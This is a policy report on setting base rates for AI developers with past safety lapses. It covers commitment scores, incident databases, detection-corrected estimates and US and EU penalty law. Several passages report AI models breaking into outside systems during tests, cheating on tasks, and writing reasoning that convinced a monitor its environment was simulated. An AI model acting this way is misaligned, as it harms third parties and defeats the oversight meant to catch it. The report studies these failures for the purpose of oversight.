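In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models for dangerous behaviour. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

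| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon | 67% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |

A company got a zero if it did what it had promised but published nothing about it, and most of the commitments did not require publication, so OpenAI's score does not mean that it broke 17% of its promises. This rule probably lowered scores most for the security of model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. The average score there was 17%, and 11 companies got zero, but a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences.

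The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Companies that made no images or audio usually got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the vague wording of the commitments was a main source of disagreement. A single round of scoring cannot show whether companies that broke a promise went on to break another.

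The four developers with known intrusions are all among the six that score highest for keeping their commitments. These companies build some of the most capable models, test them heavily and publish more about what they do. Publishing more both raises a company's score and lengthens its list of incidents, so the overlap does not mean that keeping commitments leads to intrusions.

### Why open developers look worse

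Google's case shows how much a ranking of developers by incident count can depend on disclosure. Irregular told Google about the intrusions in late July. In mid-August, the public count was three incidents for Anthropic, one each for OpenAI and Meta, and none for Google. Google's three became public in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google said they had not warranted disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped after identifying its mistake. Anthropic's July report included a case in which one of its models had also stopped after identifying its target as real.

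The number of lapses that become public depends as much on how thoroughly developers search for them as on whether they publish what they find. Anthropic reviewed its tests only because OpenAI had disclosed a breach, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything. If two developers each have ten intrusions, one might search all its records, find eight and publish them all, while the other finds two by chance and publishes one. The first would then look eight times as dangerous, although both had the same number of intrusions.

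Even a thorough search can miss the worst cases. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the most serious intrusion. The monitor accepted an argument in the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

Company filings add little information. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies that had supplied or used the systems. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings. In half the cases, they had not mentioned that type of risk either before the incident or in their next filing. US rules require them to disclose what matters to investors, so they covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news and elections. Privately held developers may not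 have to file.

Penalties can make disclosure even rarer. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine other industries. They found that few systems both teach lessons and hold companies responsible, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports.

### Incident databases without denominators

Public databases of AI incidents don't rely on developers to report their own failures, but they depend on what journalists, researchers and volunteers notice. In an older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, OpenAI and Meta were the developers with the most incidents. OpenAI's count rose sharply in 2023, after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its models may have become more dangerous, but far more people were also using them, and it is impossible to tell from the count how much each factor contributed.

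Almost half of the incidents in the tracker have no identified developer. Any of these developers could be a repeat offender or a company with no other incidents, so any repeat rate calculated from such data would be unreliable.

Duplicate records can also make one incident look like a repeat. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidate records and merged 115 that described the same events as others. The automated news monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has two entries for Meta's intrusion, both with the same date. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that no damage occurred, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) counts changes to the other company's systems as harm to property. Anyone counting entries would record a repeat by Meta within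 a day, and two levels of severity for one event.

The share of records involving real harm also depends on where the reports come from. In 336 of the registry's records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. One website supplied 75 of the 336, none of them harmful. Without that site, the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. Most reports from security researchers describe flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. A developer that invites researchers to look for flaws, as the White House commitments ask, will therefore accumulate harmless entries that an overseer could mistake for accidents. Leaving out such entries also has a drawback, since *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) criticised earlier databases for recording tangible harms but not near misses.

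The databases contain little information about whether anyone fixed the cause of an incident, which may be the most useful predictor of recurrence. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found changes to a system's design or development after only 112 of 1,060 incidents (11%), and companies made nearly all of those changes voluntarily. The true share is probably higher, because developers often fix faults without announcing the fix. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 64 reports of responses to incidents and found that only five were official responses volunteered by the developer or deployer.

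### Waymo's pauses and its crash rate

Driverless cars are one of the few AI products whose exposure to accidents is well measured. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, knows how far its cars drive, and injury crashes are hard to hide. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a closed construction area and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The company said nobody had been hurt.

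Waymo has found in its own analyses that its vehicles have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A list of incidents would still make the company look like a repeat offender, because it would show two pauses in a year.

The two records are compatible because an overall crash rate is little guide to how the cars handle construction areas on freeways. To find out whether that fault is common, an overseer would need to know how many times Waymo's cars had met such a closure. The cars run similar software, so several can make the same mistake on the same day, and each extra car adds less evidence than an independent failure would. A pause is not itself a lapse, and counting pauses as lapses would favour a company that kept driving.

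Waymo itself compared its crash rate per mile with that of human drivers rather than with that of other driverless cars. Even so, such a rate is much more informative than anything available for chatbots, because people outside the developer usually don't know how many conversations or tasks a chatbot handles for each incident.

### Whether a record carries over to the next model

Developers replace their models every few months, so an overseer has to decide how far to judge a new model by the failures of the last one. Outsiders can help by running the same tests on every model, because the results do not depend on what the developer chooses to disclose. Suppose that a tester gives the same tasks to two models from one developer, and that the older model cheats in 60% of runs and the newer one in 10%. The average of 35% describes neither model, and an overseer who relied on the older model's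 record would greatly overestimate how often the newer one cheats. The gap could come from differences in size or purpose, or from better training in the newer generation, and a comparison of only two models could not show which. The tests also would not measure how often either model causes harm in use.

Anthropic's follow-up tests provide some evidence that a fault in one model persisted in later ones, though at a lower rate. Anthropic built a simulation of its most serious intrusion and ran several models through it. Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the intrusion, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and warns that models may behave differently outside a simulation.

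How much of a problem carries over to the next model probably depends on its cause. A fault in one model's training may shrink or disappear in its successor. xAI's problem with unreviewed changes came from how the company worked, so a better model would not have fixed it.

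## How to set a base rate for an AI developer with earlier lapses

An overseer may have to decide how closely to watch an AI developer even though nobody has measured how often developers repeat lapses. The overseer can make a rough estimate by starting with how often similar developers fail and then adjusting for the developer's own record. Most of the seven steps below come from research on other industries, and the last column marks the parts that are proposed here and untested on AI developers.

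| Step | What the overseer does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the lapse and the period | Decides what counts and how far ahead to predict | Established practice |
| 2. Choose a reference group | Lists comparable developers, including those with no lapses | Established practice |
| 3. Set the exposure | Chooses a measure of activity, such as years or model releases | Established practice |
| 4. Correct for detection | Reduces the exposure to allow for lapses that nobody found | Established statistics; use on AI developers proposed here |
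| 5. Combine the group and the record | Moves the developer's own rate towards the group's average | Established statistics; use on AI developers proposed here |
| 6. Adjust for verified changes | Gives a lapse less weight if an outsider has confirmed that the cause is gone | Proposed here |
| 7. Set a review date | Fixes when to repeat the calculation | Proposed here |

### Deciding what to count

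The overseer should define a lapse before looking at the developer's record, because otherwise it can choose a definition that makes the developer look good or bad. In the example below, a serious lapse is an accident in which a model enters an outside system without permission or does serious damage. The overseer predicts one year ahead, since a longer forecast would mostly be about models that do not exist yet.

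Broken commitments should be counted separately from accidents, because nobody has shown that they predict accidents at AI developers. Several accidents with one cause should count as a single lapse if they all happened before the developer knew about the first. Otherwise, a developer with one badly configured test could appear to have failed repeatedly over a long period.

The reference group should contain developers with similar models and activities, whether or not they have had a lapse. A group of developers already in the news for their lapses would have too high an average lapse rate. The overseer should also leave out the developer it is assessing, or that developer's lapses will count twice. Under the bill text of the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the state will have to publish a list of large AI developers that have filed a disclosure statement, starting in 2027. An overseer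 could use that list to settle who is in the group before counting anyone's lapses.

Years are the simplest measure of exposure, but counting lapses per year can be unfair to a developer that releases many models. Suppose that developers in the group average 0.5 serious lapses and four model releases a year, or one lapse for every eight releases. Over two years, the expected number of lapses is one, so a developer with three has had three times as many as expected. If it released 16 models in those years, the expected number based on releases is two, and it has had only one and a half times as many.

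The best denominator for a base rate depends on the lapse. Late safety reports are best counted per release, and intrusions during tests are best counted per test run, provided that the runs are comparable. The runs behind Anthropic's two published intrusion rates were not comparable.

### Combining the group's average with the developer's record

The example uses years, to keep the arithmetic simple, and assumes at first that the overseer finds every lapse. The group's average of 0.5 lapses a year corresponds to a = 1 and b = 2 in the gamma-Poisson model, which treats the group's experience as one lapse in two years. For a developer with x lapses in t years:

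expected rate = (a + x) ÷ (b + t)

chance of at least one lapse next year = 1 − [(b + t) ÷ (b + t + 1)]^(a + x)

A developer with three lapses in two years has an expected rate of (1 + 3) ÷ (2 + 2), or 1.0 lapse a year. The chance of at least one more lapse next year is 1 − (4 ÷ 5)^4, or 59%.

| Developer | Expected lapses next year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Three lapses in two years | 1.0 | 59% |
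| No lapses in two years | 0.25 | 20% |
| Newcomer with no record | 0.5 | 33% |

The developer with three lapses has four times the expected rate of the one with none. Its expected rate is still below the 1.5 lapses a year it actually had, because part of its record is treated as bad luck in the model. It has a 41% chance of getting through the next year without a lapse, so an overseer who took one quiet year as proof of reform would often be wrong.

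A new developer should get more scrutiny than one with two clean years, because it has no safety record yet. A list of incidents doesn't distinguish between having no record and having a clean one.

These estimates are very uncertain. For the developer with three lapses, the model gives a 95% chance that the true rate is between about 0.27 and 2.2 lapses a year, and this range is based on treating the group's average as exactly right.

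### Correcting for lapses that nobody found

If each lapse has the same chance of discovery, two years with a detection rate of 30% provide as much information as 0.6 years with perfect detection. The overseer can therefore multiply the years by the detection rate, d:

expected rate = (a + x) ÷ (b + d × t)

The group's average must also cover all lapses, including undetected ones. If it comes from public records, the overseer must first correct it for the lapses those records miss.

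Suppose one developer searches its records thoroughly and finds 90% of its lapses, while another finds only 30%. Over two years, the first finds three lapses and the second finds one.

| Developer | Estimate without the correction | Estimate with the correction | Chance of at least one next year, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lapses found, 90% detection | 1.0 | 1.05 | 61% |
| One lapse found, 30% detection | 0.5 | 0.77 | 48% |

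After the correction, the first developer's estimate is a little over a third higher than the second's, down from double. Dividing each count by its detection rate suggests that both developers had about 3.3 lapses, but a single lapse found by a poor search is weak evidence, so the second developer's estimate stays closer to the group's average of 0.5.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of a low lapse rate when the search is poor. If a search finds no lapses in two years, the expected rate is 0.26 lapses per year if the search detects 90% of lapses, and 0.38 if it detects 30%.

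The detection rate is probably the hardest number to obtain. An outside auditor can help estimate it by searching the same records without seeing the developer's findings. If the auditor finds six lapses and the developer had already found four of them, the developer's estimated detection rate is about two thirds. This estimate will be too high if some lapses are hard for both to find, as when a model's written reasoning misleads every monitor that reads it. An overseer without an audit should try several detection rates and see whether its decision changes.

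### Giving credit for verified changes

A developer that has removed the cause of a lapse should be less likely to repeat it, but no study gives a reliable figure for how much less likely. A simple approach is to count the lapse as a fraction of one. Suppose two of the thorough developer's three lapses happened because test environments were connected to the internet. The developer cuts the connection, and an outside tester tries 20 times to get out of the environments and fails each time.

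Twenty failed attempts are encouraging but do not prove that the fault has gone. If each attempt had a 14% chance of success, all 20 would still fail about 5% of the time. The overseer might therefore count each of the two lapses as half a lapse, reducing the total from three to two. The expected rate would then fall from 1.05 to (1 + 2) ÷ 3.8, or 0.79. Ignoring the two lapses altogether would give 0.53, about the same as the group's average.

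The choice of one half is a judgement, and the overseer should record the reason for it. The overseer should give no credit for an announced fix until someone has checked it. A new chief executive or safety team should not earn credit by itself either, because there is only weak evidence that changes of leadership prevent repeats. Other developers also fix their faults, so the group's average already reflects some ordinary repairs, and a generous discount would count those repairs twice.

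Any credit a developer gets for its reforms should lapse if nobody keeps checking that they remain in place. Violations at companies with outside monitors returned to their earlier level after the monitors left, and NASA reversed some of the reforms it had made after Challenger.

### When to calculate again

A yearly review of the rate seems reasonable, with an earlier one after a serious lapse, a major new model or a change of ownership. If the thorough developer has no lapse in the next year, its expected rate falls from 0.79 to 0.64. The rate would reach the group's average after about two and a half years without a lapse, or after almost five if the developer had not fixed the connection.

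The developer should know this timetable in advance because, as in Harrington's model, it has less reason to improve if regaining good standing takes too long. Verified repairs let a developer regain that standing sooner than waiting for its record to age would.

### How much depends on the reference group

The next table applies four invented reference groups to the same records, again assuming the overseer finds every lapse. Each cell gives the expected rate and the chance of at least one lapse next year.

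| Reference group | Group average | Three lapses in two years | No lapses in two years | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers (a = 1, b = 2) | 0.5 | 1.0 (59%) | 0.25 (20%) | 0.5 (33%) |
| Large developers that are more alike (a = 4, b = 8) | 0.5 | 0.7 (49%) | 0.4 (32%) | 0.5 (38%) |
| Developers of the most capable models (a = 2, b = 2) | 1.0 | 1.25 (67%) | 0.5 (36%) | 1.0 (56%) |
| All AI companies (a = 0.2, b = 2) | 0.1 | 0.8 (51%) | 0.05 (4%) | 0.1 (8%) |

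The choice of comparison group matters most for developers with clean records. Their expected rate varies tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, while the rate for the developer with three lapses varies only from 0.7 to 1.25. A developer with a clean record therefore has a lot to gain from persuading the overseer to compare it with all AI companies, most of which never train a powerful model.

The first two groups have the same average but different spreads. If developers are similar, three lapses are more likely to be bad luck, so the estimate moves further towards the average. If the overseer cannot tell which group is right, it should report the range of estimates. In this example, the developer with three lapses has a higher expected rate than the one with none whichever group the overseer uses, so the choice of group does not affect which one to audit first.

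### Objections to using a developer's record

There may be too few developers to estimate a group average. If five developers have five lapses between them in two years, the average is 0.5 per developer per year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 1.17, and it would be wider if the developers differ in risk. With b held at 2, the expected yearly rate could be anywhere from 0.83 to 1.33 for a developer with three lapses, and from 0.08 to 0.58 for one with none. Five developers are also too few to show how much risk varies between them, so b is largely a guess.

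This is a good reason not to rely on small differences, such as 0.8 against 0.9, but a weaker reason to abandon the calculation. An overseer who decides without the calculation still assumes some base rate, and nobody else can check it. The ranges for three lapses and for none do not overlap here, though uncertainty about b could change that.

A developer may object that its old record describes people who have left and models it no longer runs. Rapid change is a real difficulty. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) blame the speed of change for the lack of a stable scientific consensus, and note that most AI risk-management standards predate today's general-purpose systems.

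The overseer can give older evidence less weight. Past violations at polluting plants best predicted later ones when each violation lost 10% of its weight every quarter. If the overseer discounts both the developer's lapses and its years of exposure at that rate, two years of records count as about 1.4 years. Three lapses in the latest quarter then give an expected rate of 1.17 lapses a year, and three in the earliest quarter give 0.71. The right rate of discounting for AI developers is unknown, and may be higher for faults in a model than for faults in how the company works.

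The objection that nothing carries over from one generation of models to the next also applies to good records. If it is right, a developer with two clean years and a developer with three lapses should both have the newcomer's rate of 0.5. A developer that uses this objection to have its lapses disregarded cannot consistently claim credit for its clean years.

A more serious problem is that the base rate could discourage candour. In the detection example, the developer that searched thoroughly still had the higher expected rate, partly because three lapses are stronger evidence than one. Developers could learn from this not to look for lapses. The incentive depends on how safe a developer actually is. The table gives the expected rate that developers would receive on average if the overseer knew their detection rates.

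| True lapses a year | Average estimate at 30% detection | Average estimate at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

A safer developer benefits from a thorough search for lapses, because the search can show that there was little to find. Only developers that are worse than average are harmed by one. If developers know roughly how safe they are compared with others, a refusal to search is a warning sign.

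The incentive to hide a lapse is stronger once the developer has found it. Suppose the thorough developer reports only one of its three lapses, and the overseer still believes that it finds and reports 90% of them. Its expected rate falls from 1.05 to 0.53. If the overseer later discovers the other two and cuts the assumed detection rate to 30%, the expected rate rises to 1.54. On these numbers, hiding the lapses benefits the developer unless it has more than about a 50% chance of being caught. The overseer therefore needs a separate, heavier penalty for concealment and audits that make discovery likely.

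It may also help if reports meant for learning go to a body that does not impose penalties. Wei and Heim point out that NASA, which runs the confidential reporting system for US pilots, does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity. They add that regulators may be reluctant to seek out reports that reflect badly on their own work. But an overseer cannot calculate a developer's rate of lapses from anonymous reports, so it would need a second, compulsory system for serious lapses.

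The last objection, that a record of small lapses may not predict a catastrophe, is largely right. Minor events did not predict fatal crashes at major US airlines, and BP's Texas City refinery was unsafe even though it had few injuries. Doubling a developer's expected rate of intrusions is therefore no reason to double the estimated chance that its models help someone make a biological weapon.

The absence of catastrophes is not very reassuring. If ten developers had each operated for five years without one, the annual risk per developer could still be as high as about 6%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of no catastrophe in 50 developer-years. New models may also be able to cause harm that earlier ones could not. The overseer should therefore use the base rate to decide how far to trust a developer's routine controls, and assess catastrophic risk separately by testing what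 its models can do and whether its safeguards hold. A developer with no lapses may need more scrutiny than one with three if its model is much more dangerous.

### What the law lets an overseer do with a record

An insurer or a customer can use a base rate as it likes, for example to set a premium or ask for an audit. A public authority needs legal powers to act on one, and few laws deal with general-purpose AI. Wei and Heim found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had made incident reporting compulsory for such AI. New York has since done the same.

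California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so some broken commitments are also breaches of law. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An overseer can therefore record withdrawn commitments as well as broken ones.

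SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. This definition is much narrower than that of a serious lapse in the example above. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. The only category that requires no harm is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Most of the intrusions of 2026 would probably not qualify, since there are no known injuries and the damage was far below $1 billion.

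*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, with no higher maximum for a second violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even for a developer with annual revenue of only $500 million, a $3 million penalty is 0.6% of revenue.

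The Act does not define a "subsequent violation", which could mean any violation after the first or only one that follows a court's finding about an earlier one. If a developer breaches its framework three times before anyone notices, the maximum penalty is $7 million under the first reading and $3 million, the same as in California, under the second. The Act also sets no time limit after which an old violation stops counting and does not require the violations to be similar, so New York's courts may have to settle the kind of dispute that arose over OSHA's "repeated" violations.

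New York defines a critical safety incident almost exactly as California does, but gives developers 72 hours to report one (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026). The office that receives the reports can pass them to the attorney general and can make rules requiring more information after an incident, which could include whether the developer has corrected the cause. Every two years, large developers must also file disclosure statements that list every name they do business under and, if they are privately held, their main owners. This should make it easier to track a developer that changes its name or owners.

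Outsiders will learn much less, because both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised, combined figures, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. If there are enough incidents, those figures could help estimate a group average, but an insurer could not use them to tell which developer had which lapse.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* (2026) requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made, when setting the fine. The article does not list earlier infringements, although the Commission might treat a repeat as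 more serious.

A separate list of factors applies to fines for other operators, such as companies that supply or use AI systems. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the list includes whether the operator itself notified the authorities, which gives operators some reason to be candid. Article 101, which covers providers of general-purpose models, has no such factor. Neither list names earlier infringements as a separate factor, but the one for other operators allows authorities to consider any other aggravating circumstance.

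A developer's record affects the EU's procedure more than its fines. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the European Commission normally has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuing or repeated, the five years begin only when it stops. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the provider breaks a binding commitment. It can demand access to a model's weights and the systems that run it, which would help it check whether a problem has been fixed. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

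The United States has no equivalent federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | How it would check developers |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations would assess them, with no binding federal safety standards |
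| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations would assess them, and each advanced model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies would test models against federal standards |

Any of these arrangements could give an overseer better figures for exposure and detection. The evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would be best placed to find lapses that a developer had missed or hidden, but most of that bill's measures would not start for 18 months. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require leading developers to report incidents and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow or shut down a dangerous model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

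Outside checks may come before any of these bills. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If those auditors search for lapses independently and publish how many the developer had missed, they could supply the detection rate, the input most needed for the calculation.
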